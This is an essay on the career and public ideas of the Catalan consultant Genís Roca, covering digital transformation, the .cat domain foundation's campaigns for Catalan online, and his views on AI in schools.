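# Genís Roca: his career from archaeology to digital strategy, and his public ideas

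## From archaeology to the internet and consultancy

Genís Roca is a Catalan consultant, lecturer and columnist who trained as an archaeologist and now advises organisations on how digital technology affects them. In 2008 he and Josep Salvatella founded RocaSalvatella, a Barcelona consultancy on digital business. He has also been president of Fundació .cat, the private non-profit foundation that manages the .cat internet domain for the Catalan language and culture. According to UIC Barcelona's *Masterclass with Genís Roca*, the newspaper El Mundo nominated him in 2013 and 2014 as one of the 25 most influential Spanish people on the internet, for his ability to make sense of technological and economic change. He also appears on the radio, and public institutions invite him to speak. AOC, the public body that helps Catalan administrations put their services online, announced him as the opening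 speaker of a congress on digital government in Barcelona in March 2025.

### Archaeology and a business degree

Roca's field was the Lower Palaeolithic, the first age of stone tools, which began about three million years ago. In a 2018 interview with The New Barcelona Post, *After kryptonite comes big data*, he explained in two ways how he had moved from archaeology to data. He said first that so little survives from the period that an archaeologist needs a great deal of science and data to work out what happened. He also said that archaeology studies human activity, which always involves technology. By technology he means any technical knowledge that people apply to nature in order to live better, including farming.

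He had explained himself a little differently seven years earlier in *Facebook is the internet's disco* (2011), an interview with UOC, Catalonia's online university. Asked what was left of the archaeologist, he laughed and answered "Everything". He said archaeologists use surviving clues to understand how human groups changed, and are not experts in making flint knives. He saw his work on the internet in the same way. He was interested in how blogs affected groups of people, and not much in how to set one up.

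Roca gave both answers in retrospect, while working as a consultant, and a neat link between his unusual degree and his later work is useful to him as a professional speaker. The answers are therefore better evidence of how he thinks than of how his career happened. In both, he starts with what people do together and then turns to the tools. Archaeology also seems to have left him with an interest in change over long periods. In 2018 he estimated that the move to farming had taken five thousand years and the industrial revolution 150, and he guessed that the present change might take 80.

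Neither AOC nor Barcelona Metròpolis, the city's magazine, names an employer or project from Roca's first years on the internet in Catalonia, nor does any firmer source.

Roca appears to hold an Executive MBA, a master's degree in management for people already in work, from Esade, a business school in Barcelona. The web address of a page from its alumni association, ESADE Alumni's *DKV Health Insurance*, still includes the label "EMBA 02" for him, although the page now advertises medical cover. Esade puts "EMBA 04" after the name of his future partner, Salvatella, and says he completed the Executive MBA. On that pattern, Roca belonged to the class of 2002 and Salvatella to the class of 2004. Whether they met through the school is unknown.

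### RocaSalvatella

The firm that the two men opened in 2008 became known for selling advice on digital transformation, which means redesigning how an organisation works and what it offers because of digital technology, rather than copying existing processes onto computers. An insurer that puts its paper claim form on a website has copied a process, but it begins to transform itself if it also changes who decides the claim, on what data and how fast. Transformation is much harder to do from inside because it moves authority between departments, so organisations hire outside advisers to help.

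RocaSalvatella's consultants look for what digital technology could do for a client's business, settle a strategy, guide its execution and help manage the change in the organisation and its culture. This description comes from *RocaSalvatella*, an undated profile by Tech Barcelona, the association that promotes the city's technology sector. According to the profile, the firm works with executives of large companies in several sectors and has 70 staff and offices in Barcelona, Madrid and Bogotá.

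Salvatella brought a more conventional background. According to Esade, he has more than 25 years of management experience in retail, higher education, content companies and start-ups. He has also taught in Esade's department of general management and strategy.

In the firm's early years, many companies were still deciding whether to let their employees use social networks. Roca told UOC in 2011 about an airline that had no Twitter account but watched Twitter for passengers who had lost their luggage and contacted them to help. He also described a well-known bank where some of the branches with the worst sales began to collaborate over the internet and later led their region in mortgages. He named neither company and did not say whether either was a client. The bank example is weak evidence, since he gave no figures and did not say what else had changed at those branches. He admitted that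 in many cases he could not show a reluctant director how social networks would improve results.

The only named clients come from an undated CV on the recruitment site Skills Provision, belonging to a manager who founded and ran ressulta, the group's digital marketing arm, from November 2012. By the manager's account, ressulta built a team of 20 people and passed one million euros in revenue, and its online-sales clients included FC Barcelona, the motorway operator Abertis and the brewer Damm. A job applicant has reason to present such a record favourably, and these clients of the marketing arm may not have bought strategic advice from the parent firm.

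RocaSalvatella and Esade also organised #digitalTHINK, a conference that brought executives together. More than 150 people attended the second edition, according to Esade's *Omnichannel approaches, collaborative work and personalisation*. Speakers came from organisations including Banc Sabadell, the Barcelona transport operator TMB, the airline Vueling, Airbnb, HP and LinkedIn. Roca spoke as a partner in RocaSalvatella. Such an event lets a consultancy meet the people who buy its services, though the speakers' organisations were not necessarily its clients.

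The firm later moved beyond advice. Tech Barcelona (2021) reported that its Digital Ventures unit was building new businesses with corporations and investors, from spotting the opportunity through testing and launch to growth. Barcelona Technology School's *Lluc Guarro* (2025) lists Guarro as RocaSalvatella's "Digital & AI Business Director", in charge of projects on customer experience, data and AI. In March 2025, Tech Barcelona (2025) called the firm "an innovation and digital business consultancy" and announced that it would coordinate a working group on the future of mobility, with Seat Code and Freenow among the participants.

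### The change of president

Roca's title at the firm has varied. UIC Barcelona called him managing director in a notice from 2014 or later, and Barcelona Metròpolis listed him as founder and president in July 2022. By 14 March 2025 Salvatella was president, according to Tech Barcelona. If the magazine's entry was up to date, Salvatella took over during those 32 months. No announcement of the change has been found, so the exact date and the reason remain unknown.

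Tech Barcelona's undated profile of RocaSalvatella seems to contradict this, because it lists Roca as president, Salvatella as chief executive and Marc Cortés as managing director. The profile was probably updated only in part, with the old names left in place. It calls the firm a "global partner" of the association, a status the firm acquired in March 2025, when Salvatella was already president. Cortés has also left his post. Esade's *Marc Cortés* describes his 14 years as managing partner in the past tense, and those years can hardly have ended before 2022, since the firm opened in 2008. The staff figure of 70 may be as old as the list of directors.

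AOC introduced Roca as the founder of RocaSalvatella ahead of his talk on 12 March 2025, two days before Tech Barcelona quoted Salvatella as the consultancy's president. It said he divided his time between projects of social interest, advising companies and explaining technology to the public. Fifteen months later, Universidad ORT Uruguay's *Genís Roca examines the impact of AI on communication and organizations* (2026) presented him as a consultant, speaker and strategic adviser and did not mention RocaSalvatella. He seems to work mainly under his own name now. Neither institution says whether he still owns part of the consultancy.

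### Teaching, boards and the media

Roca's best-documented university post was at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. He signed an essay for its business school in February 2022 as director of the Postgraduate Course in Digital Transformation of Organisations, and Barcelona Metròpolis listed him in the same post that July. There is no later confirmation that he directs the course. He still had a link with the school in 2026, when he gave an online class on AI to master's students at Universidad ORT Uruguay under an exchange agreement between the two institutions.

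In *Reconsidering what training means*, Roca (2022) examined the Catalan and Spanish words for training, *formació* and *formación*. He argued that forming people means giving them a shape, which presupposes a model. Someone who trains firefighters, for example, has an idea of how a firefighter should be. Roca found this approach somewhat industrial and poorly suited to organisations that keep revising their processes and business models. He thought courses should help people take on several shapes, so he advised students to look for places that mix disciplines or, if they chose a narrow course, to pick one unlike what they already knew.

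Roca also advised employers deciding between two accountants to "choose the one who plays the bass". He offered no evidence that musical accountants keep better books, and his parallel example of a surgeon who reads Chekhov is an easy choice because he assumes the two candidates are otherwise identical. Still, the essay is revealing about Roca, an archaeologist who runs a consultancy, because the person he recommends is much like him, someone who has done three or four very different things in life and would not mind changing to a fifth.

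His other teaching has been mostly occasional. As of 2022, he had lectured at more than twenty universities and business schools, according to Barcelona Metròpolis. He gave a class to master's students in cultural management at UIC Barcelona. In 2018 he advised EduCaixa, the schools programme of the "la Caixa" social project, on a course about big data. He told The New Barcelona Post that the course would make pupils aware of the data they generate, what large organisations can do with it, and how they might use data themselves to improve society or defend a cause.

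According to Barcelona Metròpolis, in July 2022 he sat on the board of directors of RACC, the Catalan automobile club, and was a trustee of three foundations: Fundació Enciclopèdia Catalana, which is behind the Catalan-language encyclopaedia; Ship2B, which supports businesses with a social purpose; and Fundació Escoles Garbí, which works in education. AOC wrote in 2025 that he belonged to boards and advisory councils in government, the private sector and the non-profit world, but it named only the .cat foundation. It is therefore unclear which of the four 2022 seats he still holds.

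According to UIC Barcelona, Foment del Treball, the Catalan employers' association, gave Roca an award as best speaker of the year in 2010. His consultancy had opened only two years earlier. By July 2022 he had regular segments on two radio stations, the public Catalunya Ràdio and the private RAC1, and contributed to several newspapers and television channels. Barcelona Metròpolis has also published his writing on unequal access to digital technology.

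In 2025 he was also writing a very short column every weekday for Via Empresa, a Catalan business news site, called "Toc de Roca" (roughly "a touch of Roca"). He collects his press pieces in a free Substack newsletter. Reletter's directory entry *genís roca* listed the Catalan edition as weekly, with 243 issues by late 2025; at that pace, it would have started in the first half of 2021. A separate Spanish edition had 191 issues when Reletter's *genís roca (esp)* listed it.

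The pieces are conversational and often begin with something from domestic life. In one from 2025, he dated the present to the third year "d.Ch.", after ChatGPT, a play on the Catalan abbreviation for "after Christ". In another, he adds up the photographs a family takes on a summer trip, 54 on one phone and 48 on the next, and predicts that almost none will become part of anyone's memories.

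## Digital transformation as a change of culture

In May 2016, eight years after opening RocaSalvatella, Roca told a forum of human resources managers why he thought digital transformation was a matter of culture. The human resources association Aedipe Catalunya organised the forum, and VIA Empresa (2016), the news site that later carried his daily column, reported the talk.

Roca argued that companies can copy each other's technology, so one that gets ahead through technology alone will soon lose its lead. In his view, the lasting advantage comes from digital culture. By this he meant approaching business by thinking of the internet as a place where people do things, and asking what the company could do there. That question concerns the whole business, so he concluded that general management has to answer it.

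The first premise is true of much technology. Two hotels can buy the same booking system, for example. But the premise is false where a company owns something that its competitors cannot buy, such as a patent, a large store of data or a network of users. The argument also assumes that culture is harder to copy than technology, which Roca did not defend in the reported talk. This is plausible, since a company can install software in months but may need years to change how its managers make decisions. Still, a consultancy that sells help with cultural change has to believe that its clients can acquire a new culture, and if they can, their competitors could hire a consultancy and do the same.

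Roca used his audience's use of email as an everyday example of culture at work, calling email the "notary" of organisations. Young people start using it when they get a job, he said, because everything at work has to leave a record. He also thought employers should still look for the basic skills of thinking, reading, summarising and leading in recruits, but should check them again in a digital setting, which had changed them.

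### Airbnb and Meliá

His main example was Airbnb, the website where people rent rooms and homes to travellers. He said its technology was no more complicated than that of the Spanish hotel chain Meliá, and he attributed its success to a chief executive with digital culture.

The comparison is weak because the two companies differ in much more than culture. A hotel chain has to build, lease or manage each new hotel. Airbnb's hosts supply the rooms, so the company can grow in a city without building anything. It also benefits from a network effect, because more hosts attract more guests, who attract more hosts. A competitor that copied the website would still have no flats to offer. Price matters too. Les Roches' *What's in store for the future of hospitality*, a report on a 2016 forum at the hotel school, attributed the appeal of services like Airbnb to competitive prices and a feeling of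 authenticity. In many cities, hosts also began letting rooms without the licences that hotels needed.

Roca could fairly reply that it took digital culture to think of a marketplace for other people's rooms, since hotel executives had the same internet and did not build one. That would explain where the idea came from, but the network effect better explains why the company's lead lasted. Competitors could copy the technology behind it without gaining the same advantage. Roca also chose a company that had already succeeded. Many start-ups with digitally minded founders fail, and he offered no way to recognise digital culture before a company succeeds or fails.

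Airbnb's description of itself gives his view some support. In an account published by Tech Barcelona, the company called itself a "liquid organisation", whose teams break up as soon as they find a solution, and said this had contributed to its rapid growth. Successful companies often credit their own way of working, so this is only weak evidence. Meliá was also aware of the subject. Cercle d'Economia's *Ocupación, salarios y formación en el era digital* (2016) reports that one of its vice-presidents, Josep Maria Dalmau, took part in a debate on work in the digital era later in May 2016. The slides filed under his name, whose copyright belongs to the consultancy Accenture (2016), include the claim that 95% of people value culture over salary.

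In late 2020 Roca explained more precisely what Airbnb did differently, in a talk to public managers that Barcelona's provincial council published in Küppers, Ramon-Cortés and colleagues' *Cicle de converses directives* (2021). He said that most organisations work on small continuous improvements and on innovations that are three or four years away, while Airbnb had chosen to work between the two, on new things that would bring results by the following year at the latest. To do that, a company has to test its ideas this year, so its managers start asking how soon they can put one in front of a real user. Roca said that all the organisations he knew were trying to do this in eight or nine weeks. This describes digital culture better than the 2016 account, because outsiders can measure how many weeks a company takes, but he did not show that the faster companies did better.

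### Who should be in charge

To explain why the job now fell to general management, Roca divided the history of the internet into three periods.

| Period | Who or what was on the internet | Department in charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2005 | Large institutions | Technology |
| 2005–2015, "web 2.0" | The general public, as the technology became simpler | Marketing |
| From 2015, digital transformation | Connected objects as well as people | General management |

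The scheme is simplified, and its first row is exaggerated, since many households were already online well before 2005. In the 2020 talk, Roca himself recalled joining the computing centre of the Autonomous University of Barcelona at the end of the 1980s, when users shared one central machine.

His firm had helped collect evidence on the last column. In June 2015, the Barcelona business school EADA presented a survey of more than 600 managers that it had worked on with RocaSalvatella and another firm, Penteo (EADA, 2015). The study, RocaSalvatella's *Nivel digital directivo* (2015), found that marketing led digital strategy, followed by IT, and attributed this to companies largely equating digital business with digital marketing. A year later, Roca told the forum that the subject was "now" one for management. His own firm's latest figures pointed to marketing, so his statement was advice,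 or perhaps a forecast.

This proved to be a good forecast. In the second survey, which EADA (2017) presented with RocaSalvatella, 37% of managers said general management was leading the change in their company, while 20% named IT and 17% marketing. In the third, according to EADA's *La transformación digital ya es una decisión estratégica para las empresas* (2018), general management led the change in 54% of organisations.

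The details fit Roca's scheme less well. In 2017 most managers still did not name general management, and IT was ahead of marketing, although in his scheme IT had handed over the lead in 2005. A larger gap is that the main question was about who leads, so these percentages cannot show whether companies do better when general management is in charge, as Roca's argument implies. The managers' average score for digital maturity did not rise as general management took over (it was 6.1 out of 10 in 2017 and 5.9 in 2018), though this is a rough, self-reported measure.

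The scores within the 2017 survey support Roca's view more strongly. Managers rated themselves 7.1 for using digital skills in their own daily work, 5.5 in their teams, 4.9 across the organisation and 4.6 in dealings outside it. If those ratings were accurate, managers could use the tools but had trouble changing the company with them, which is roughly what Roca had been saying.

RocaSalvatella sold advice to senior executives, so it stood to benefit from the finding that digital transformation was their responsibility. In EADA's announcement of the 2017 results, Gerard Vélez, RocaSalvatella's director of digital transformation, said companies had learned that digital matters affected their strategy and might require them to redesign their business model. EADA also stood to benefit, since the study's director ran its course on managing digital transformation.

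The 2015 study's questions also followed RocaSalvatella's own model of eight digital competences. This was apparently the model published in Magro, Salvatella and colleagues (2014), *Competencias digitales para el éxito profesional*, a company booklet that Vélez co-wrote. The study's first conclusion was that digital transformation is social, cultural and economic, and not technological. But the competence questions had asked managers to rate themselves on tasks such as searching the internet, sharing documents and tracking what customers said online. No set of answers could have shown whether transformation is cultural, so the firm had listed its starting assumption among its findings.

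### Four checks on management

Roca also gave the human resources managers a way to judge whether a company's leadership had really changed. He credited it to MIT, but VIA Empresa's report gives no author or title. The first check is whether the management team has a clear vision of how digital technology will affect the business. He thought this very hard to achieve, because the whole team has to agree. The second is whether the managers act on the vision and make decisions, which he said was especially difficult in large companies. The third is whether their teams are engaged enough to carry out those decisions. The last is whether the managers use new technology, as it arrives, to renew the vision, which returns them to the first check.

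For an insurer, the vision might be that customers will expect an answer to a simple claim within an hour. Its managers would then have to decide who loses the power to approve such claims, and persuade the claims staff to change how they work. Once the faster service was running, they would have to use its data to reconsider the vision.

To keep the transformation moving, Roca recommended a two- or three-year plan that the company reviews every few months, and a project manager with enough influence to tell directors which areas were falling behind. He joked that people used to know their company hated them when it put them in charge of the intranet, and that now it put them in charge of digital transformation. The joke fits a project manager who lacks that influence.

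The checks are sensible, but a company could pass all four with a mistaken vision. Little in them is specific to digital technology, either. A manufacturer that wanted to start exporting would also need a shared vision, decisions, willing teams and regular revision. Roca might not object to this, since in the 2020 talk he recommended a book by Marcel Planellas that summarises thirty established theories of management, and told his audience to be "classics" when they managed. But if the old methods are enough, it is less clear what is specifically digital about the culture he describes.

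### Copying a process or redesigning it

The clearest case for a distinct way of thinking is in Roca's slides from November 2020, *Societat en transformació, Negocis en transformació, Públics en transformació*. He reserved even the word "digitising" for redesigning a process (Roca, 2020).

His example was a visit to the doctor. Patients now call the doctor when they feel ill, but in the redesigned service the doctor calls patients who still feel well to warn them that they are about to fall ill. In his talk to the public managers, Roca described someone who has had three heart attacks and wears a sensor. He said, without giving a source, that vital signs begin to change about half an hour before an attack. The sensor detects the change, and somebody calls the patient in time to help.

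During the pandemic, Roca's medical centre had offered him appointments in person, by phone or by video. The video appointment copies the old process, because the patient still has to notice a problem and ask for help. With the sensor, the service begins before the patient notices anything, so somebody has to watch the data. Roca suggested that Barcelona's Hospital Clínic was not organised to look at data and ring people up, and wondered whether an insurer, the social security system, Google or Apple would do the job.

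The example supports him well on one point, since buying sensors would not settle whose job it was to make the call. It also shows that he overstated his case in 2016 when he said that technology was not the driver of change, because without the sensor there is nothing to redesign around. The wording in the slides, that the driver of change is "no longer" technology, is more careful.

Interacció's *Digitalització no és innovació* (2021), from the cultural policy centre of Barcelona's provincial council, draws a similar distinction for the arts. It argues that many local authorities moved activities online during the pandemic without a strategy or specialist staff, and that this was not necessarily innovation. This support for Roca's view is not fully independent, because the council had invited him to speak to its managers. Interacció is also more forgiving than Roca about copying existing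 activities online, which it considers understandable in an emergency. An online form that saves people a trip to the town hall is useful even if the rest of the procedure stays the same.

Roca's slides include part of what looks like a real work plan, apparently for an insurer, since it mentions claims and reinsurance. Most of the projects concern customers and intermediaries. Five seem to make up the "culture" part: a communication plan, a review of the rules on social networks, an internal chat, a new staff portal and a knowledge-management tool. Three of those are software. Changing a culture is hard to schedule, so even a consultant who believes in it may end up planning software projects.

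### "Seven or eight times"

To explain why digital transformation matters, Roca told the 2016 forum that society reorders itself whenever the way people transmit knowledge changes, and that this had happened only seven or eight times in history. The English version of his sentence is garbled, so the exact wording is uncertain. He gave writing and printing as examples, and said that power had gathered around the new ability each time.

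This seems to contradict his claim that technology does not drive change, since writing and printing are technologies. The two ideas are compatible if they apply at different scales. A new technology that reaches everyone can change a society, but because every company has it, it gives none of them an advantage.

Roca's count of eight is harder to defend, because nobody can check it without a list. In 2018 he told The New Barcelona Post that writing had given power to the scribes of ancient Egypt and later to the monasteries, until printing ended their control. Scribes and monks both copied by hand, so his examples amount to writing, printing and the internet. Other writers also list only a few changes, and their lists differ. The historian Bermejo Barrera (2022), in *Información, comunicación e historia*, distinguishes oral, written and electronic systems, which leaves printing without a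 system of its own. For reading alone, Izquierdo's *Tecnologies de la lectura* picks out writing, the codex (the bound book with pages) and printing. Together, these lists contain five changes: speech, writing, the codex, printing and digital media. Roca could reach eight by adding the alphabet, the telegraph and broadcasting, but he would have to show that each one reordered society.

His training in archaeology gives him a long view of history, but it helps him less here than one might expect. His own period, the Lower Palaeolithic, ended long before writing began. Its stone tools show that people taught each other techniques over a very long time, but they provide very little evidence of who held power. In 2018 he estimated how long the transitions to farming and to industry took, but these were mainly changes in how people produced food and goods.

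Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society by its own logic, would object to the word "whenever". Korean printers used metal type before Gutenberg, without setting off an upheaval like Europe's. Literacy, trade, religion and government must therefore have shaped the effects of printing. Interacció quotes a version of this objection from the writer Ramón Zallo, who says the internet and digitisation are only "techno-social devices" and the real debate is about society, democracy and social rights.

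Roca accepts much of this. In 2018 he complained that people talk about technology as if it had intentions, when in his view it amplifies what is already there. He can therefore keep a weaker claim, that a new way of passing on knowledge reopens the question of who holds power, but people decide the answer. In his talk to the public managers, he said that every technological revolution needs a social movement to correct it. He compared digital technology with fire, saying that whoever first mastered it surely got burned, and that people took precautions and kept using it.

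## The .cat foundation and rights in a digital society

Roca can help with that kind of correction as president of Accent Obert, the foundation that manages the .cat internet domain. The foundation was called Fundació .cat until June 2025. The domain began as a public campaign. In 2004, 65,468 people, 2,615 companies and 98 organisations backed the application for it, according to the foundation's annual report, *Memòria d'activitats 2025* (2026).

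### A domain without a country

A domain ending, such as .com, is the last part of a web address. Two-letter endings belong to countries and territories, so campaigners who asked for .ct in 1996 failed because Catalonia was not an independent state. In 2003 ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names, began to consider endings for communities. In September 2005 it approved .cat, the first domain for a language or culture, for what Gerrand (2006), a telecommunications professor in Melbourne, called the Catalan linguistic and cultural community.

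Under ICANN's *cat Registry Agreement* (2005), the foundation is the registry, so it keeps the master list of names ending in .cat. Its role began when the root servers, at the top of the internet's address system, started directing .cat queries to servers the foundation had chosen. Customers buy names from 69 accredited companies, which pay the foundation. Registration has been open to the Catalan-speaking community worldwide since April 2006, and about 17% of the names belong to holders outside the Catalan-speaking territories.

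Públic's *Vint anys del domini .cat* reported more than 118,000 active .cat domains on 19 August 2026. The foundation had over 112,000 in April 2017 and still only 112,729 at the end of 2024, before a rise of almost 3% in 2025. Of its customers, 86.6% renew their names, compared with 75.3% for .com and .net.

Those renewals pay for most of what the foundation does. By its provisional figures for 2025, domains brought in €1.82 million of its €2.33 million income and cost €553,000 to run. Of the €1.27 million left over, €874,000 went to central costs and €75,000 to the new brand. The rest helped to cover projects, which cost €341,000 more than they earned. The central costs may include staff who work on projects, so actual spending on projects could be higher. The foundation can therefore campaign without relying on a government for most of its money, as long as people keep paying for .cat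 names.

### Roca's presidency

MDWiki's *Fundació puntCat* dates the foundation to 28 December 2004. Salvador Alegret, who represented the Catalan language academy, was president until December 2011, when Ricard Huguet of the business association FemCAT replaced him. Accent Obert's *New president for Fundació puntCAT* records that Huguet resigned because FemCAT wanted changes, and that Manel Sanromà, one of the original promoters of .cat, took over in April 2017.

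Later that month the board decided to join the National Pact for the Referendum, which supported a vote on Catalan independence. Accent Obert's *Fundació puntCAT accedes to the National Pact for the Referendum* describes this as putting the foundation "at the service of Catalonia". On 20 September, as the Spanish authorities tried to stop the vote, police searched the foundation's offices. By December Alegret was president again, and he handed over to Carles Salvadó, who promised to make the foundation a champion of the free internet, according to Accent Obert's *Fundació puntCAT faces a new stage with Carles Salvadó*.

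Roca was president by July 2022, when Barcelona Metròpolis last updated its biography of him. No record of when he was first elected has been found. Accent Obert's *Genís Roca reaffirms his leadership at the helm of Fundació .cat* reports that the board later re-elected him unanimously for three more years. The announcement is undated, but it uses the foundation's old name, so the vote probably took place before June 2025. He was still president in February 2026, and there is no later sign of a successor.

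Roca represents Òmnium Cultural, a Catalan cultural association, on the foundation's board. Thirteen organisations have seats and each chooses its own representative, so his position depends on Òmnium as well as on the board's votes. Huguet lost the presidency when the organisation he represented wanted a change.

On his re-election, Roca said he wanted to expand the foundation's purpose from managing .cat to defending the cultural rights of Catalan speakers in digital society. The foundation then took the name Accent Obert, which means "open accent", the mark on the last letter of *català*. ".cat defines a product; Accent Obert defines a mission," Roca said in the announcement by Accent Obert (2025). The foundation also changed its board, statutes and organisation, so he could say it had done the kind of redesign he recommends to companies.

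The change of purpose is partly one of emphasis, since the foundation had promoted Catalan online from the start. One of its earlier projects helped more than 1,800 small shops get their first website. Unlike promotion, a right places an obligation on someone, but Roca's statement did not say who owed Catalan speakers what, or under which law. The foundation controls the list of .cat names but has no such power over Google or Apple. In February 2026 it said it would propose new legal measures for the digital world. Until such measures exist, it has to rely mainly on persuasion.

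### What the right would require

A platform that respected such a right would offer its menus in Catalan and make Catalan content easy to find, but many do not. El Món's *Aquestes són les plataformes que ignoren el català* (2026) describes a study in which the foundation and Softcatalà, an association that translates software, examined 342 digital tools. They put Catalan's coverage at 42%, and LinkedIn and Duolingo were among the platforms that left the language out. Joan Abellà, the foundation's director, had estimated in August that people could live about half of their digital lives in Catalan.

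Almost 29,000 films and episodes have Catalan sound or subtitles, but only 6,800 of them are available in cinemas or on demand, according to Accent Obert's *Punt i accent* (2026). Roca helped present this diagnosis in February.

At a minimum, browsers and search engines would have to respect the language a user has chosen and handle Catalan spelling in web addresses. Only 1.1% of .cat domains contain characters specific to Catalan, and Accent Obert attributes this to "invisible barriers". The foundation held a conference on the subject in June 2025.

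Voice assistants would have to understand and speak Catalan, which Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant traditionally did not do. Roca expects generative AI to make this easier, because any assistant built on a model that works well in Catalan could use that ability. The foundation plans to press the companies to include Catalan when they adopt such models.

All 12 of the main commercial chatbots that the foundation checked could hold a written conversation in Catalan, though only four listed it as a supported language and three could converse in it aloud. The foundation worries more about quality. A student who gets better answers in Spanish or English has a reason to stop using Catalan, even though nobody has forbidden it. A model trained on few Catalan texts may also write flat Catalan full of phrases copied from other languages, or reflect another culture's assumptions.

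To measure this, the foundation proposed giving chatbots the exams that people in the Catalan-speaking territories take, from the end of primary school to university entrance and the driving theory test. The idea is good but has two weaknesses. Past papers are often online, so the answers may be in a model's training data. And a good mark in Catalan would not show whether the model does better in Spanish, which is the comparison that matters if the fear is that people will switch. Giving each exam in both languages would solve the second problem. No results have been found so far.

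### Rights and demand

Roca's own account of how technology companies choose languages makes the idea of a right harder to apply. He says they count the users they detect for each language, and that few people set their devices to Catalan. The foundation estimates that homes in Spain's Catalan-speaking territories have 20 to 25 million computers, phones and tablets, and that companies and institutions have another 6 to 8 million. Only one in five is set to Catalan. Even committed speakers often search in another language. Accent Obert's *Almost 45% of Catalan speakers in Catalonia do not use Catalan to* puts the share who do not search in Catalan on sites such as Google and YouTube at almost 45%.

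In October 2025 the foundation and three other organisations launched Configura, a campaign that shows people how to change the language settings on their devices. By the time of the annual report, 3,000 people had clicked "Done" on its website. That is very few compared with the more than 20 million devices set to other languages, but people may have changed their settings without clicking. The foundation has since reported a rising trend.

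The campaign makes sense as a way to influence companies, but it treats Catalan speakers as a market. A right is supposed to hold even when few people use it. Abellà (2026) notes in *Primer va ser el punt. Ara toca posar-hi l'accent* that only 32.6% of Catalonia's population use Catalan most often. If that share keeps falling, the commercial argument will weaken when speakers most need protection.

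Persuasion has worked best with carmakers. In January 2025 the Chinese manufacturer BYD added Catalan to its vehicles with help from the Alliance for the Digital Presence of Catalan, a group of organisations that includes the foundation. In December, after months of talks in which the Alliance had proposed the technical solution, it announced that Catalan was coming to Seat's Cupra cars. These results are clear but limited. None of the ten best-selling cars in Spain in 2025 offered Catalan on its screens, though four of the ten best-selling electric cars did.

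### The agreement with FC Barcelona

By early 2023, Catalan web pages were losing their search rankings to versions of the same pages in other languages, even for users who had set their browsers to prefer Catalan. Roca and Joan Laporta, the president of FC Barcelona, signed a one-year agreement on the problem. Unilateral's *La pèrdua de visibilitat del català en els resultats de cerca web* (2023) dates the agreement to June 2023.

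According to FC Barcelona, the club agreed to provide data from its website for a report on how search engines treated Catalan pages. A site that publishes the same content in several languages lets researchers compare how much traffic each version gets. The club already belonged to the foundation's board, where Elena Fort, the vice-president who signed alongside Laporta, now represents it.

No figures were found showing that the club's Catalan pages recovered their places in search results, and Unilateral still described the problem as unsolved that July. In February 2025 the foundation made a similar agreement with Barcelona's provincial council. *La Diputació de Barcelona i la Fundació .cat col·laboraran per analitzar si* (Gutiérrez López, 2025) still presented discrimination by search engines as a question to investigate. A year later the foundation said some Catalan sites were not visible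 enough.

The foundation did improve its measurements. It now has more than 50 sensors that run automatic searches from different places and record the first ten results on Google. ICANN has also given it more than €300,000 to study how search engines treat regional and cultural domains, in a project due to end in April 2027. By repeating its measurements, the foundation could at least tell whether a later change helped.

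LaLiga, the Spanish football league, took measures against pirated broadcasts that led to automatic blocking of whole groups of websites. The foundation detected more than 2,300 affected .cat domains and built a system to spot the blocks and help the owners. This was its clearest case of a digital right, because legitimate sites became unreachable through no fault of their owners, whatever the site's language. The case is awkward for the board, since FC Barcelona plays in LaLiga.

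### "It's not a divide, it's a chasm"

Roca had set out a broader view of digital rights in July 2022 in *It's not a divide, it's a chasm*, an essay for Barcelona Metròpolis. He argued that people now need the internet to work, keep in touch with their children's school, consult a doctor and take part in public life. In his view, anyone who cannot use it properly loses those rights in practice, so the state should guarantee access as it guarantees schooling and justice.

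He gave three causes of exclusion. The first is a missing or poor connection. In Spain, 21% of rural households had no internet, and in Barcelona 8.1% of households had none. The second is a lack of skills, which he thought had little to do with age. He preferred to ask how many hours people had spent using digital technology, and how many of those hours went into solving real problems. The third is biased algorithms, such as a bank's system that refuses loans to people from poor neighbourhoods. He cited no particular system, but the Catalan search problem fits this cause well, because a user with a fast connection and the right settings could still get the page in Spanish.

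The essay does not mention language, although Roca was already president of the foundation. The omission points to a difference between internet access and language as causes. Someone without internet may be unable to book a doctor's appointment, whereas almost all Catalan speakers in Spain can book one in Spanish. Having to use Spanish does less harm to each person, but the harm builds up across the community as people get used to leaving Catalan aside. "Cultural rights" therefore describes what the foundation defends better than "access" does.

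Roca used Spain's high-speed railway as his model for providing internet connections. He wrote that the state had paid for more than 3,400 kilometres of track, at an average of €25 million per kilometre, because it considered the network to be in the public interest. On those figures, the track cost about €85 billion. He did not estimate the cost of guaranteed internet access.

The figures have also changed. Cercle Tecnològic's *Informe Década Digital. Cataluña 2025* (2025) reports that 98% of Catalan households use the internet and that fibre reaches 97%. Cities for Digital Rights' *Barcelona, the capital of technological humanism* cites a 2020 city survey which found that 1% of inhabitants lacked internet for economic reasons, so price seems to have been a small part of the problem in Barcelona even then. At least in Catalonia, skills and biased systems are now the more important parts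 of his case, and a national network would not fix them.

One objection is that Roca takes for granted that everything has become digital, when institutions chose to make it so. A town hall that closes its counter and accepts applications only online shuts out residents who cannot use its website, and it could let them back in by reopening the counter. On this view, people have a right to the service itself, and the institution has a duty to keep an offline way of getting it. Canòdrom, a Barcelona centre that exhibited an installation on the digital divide, reports a similar warning from social movements that a one-way move to digital leaves many people behind.

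Roca could answer that a counter is no use during a lockdown and cannot give a village the connection its residents need to work from home. He could also say that an offline service may become slow and poor once most people stop using it. Those are good reasons to build the network, but they do not justify closing the counter. A person who is 85 and ill should not have to learn advanced digital skills to get service. Roca's own medical centre still offered appointments in person during the pandemic. His railway comparison also supports keeping the counter, since Spain kept its roads open when it built the fast trains.

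## Artificial intelligence as a test of institutions

In October 2026 Roca presented his ideas about organisations to an audience concerned with schools. Abacus, a Catalan cooperative that sells books and school supplies, invited him to speak about AI at its annual day of talks, which was devoted to the centenary of the educator Marta Mata. In *Què fem amb la IA a l’escola?* ("What do we do with AI at school?"), which he published on 26 October, Roca (2026) argued that AI exposes more problems than it creates.

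The month before, according to the Catalan news outlet 3CatInfo's *Dimiteix un enginyer d'Anthropic que alerta que "la IA ens podria matar* (2026), the engineer Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and said that AI could kill us by the end of the decade. Roca was worried instead about badly run institutions. He thought people had put up with them for too long, and that AI would force people to admit it.

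### Old faults in a mirror

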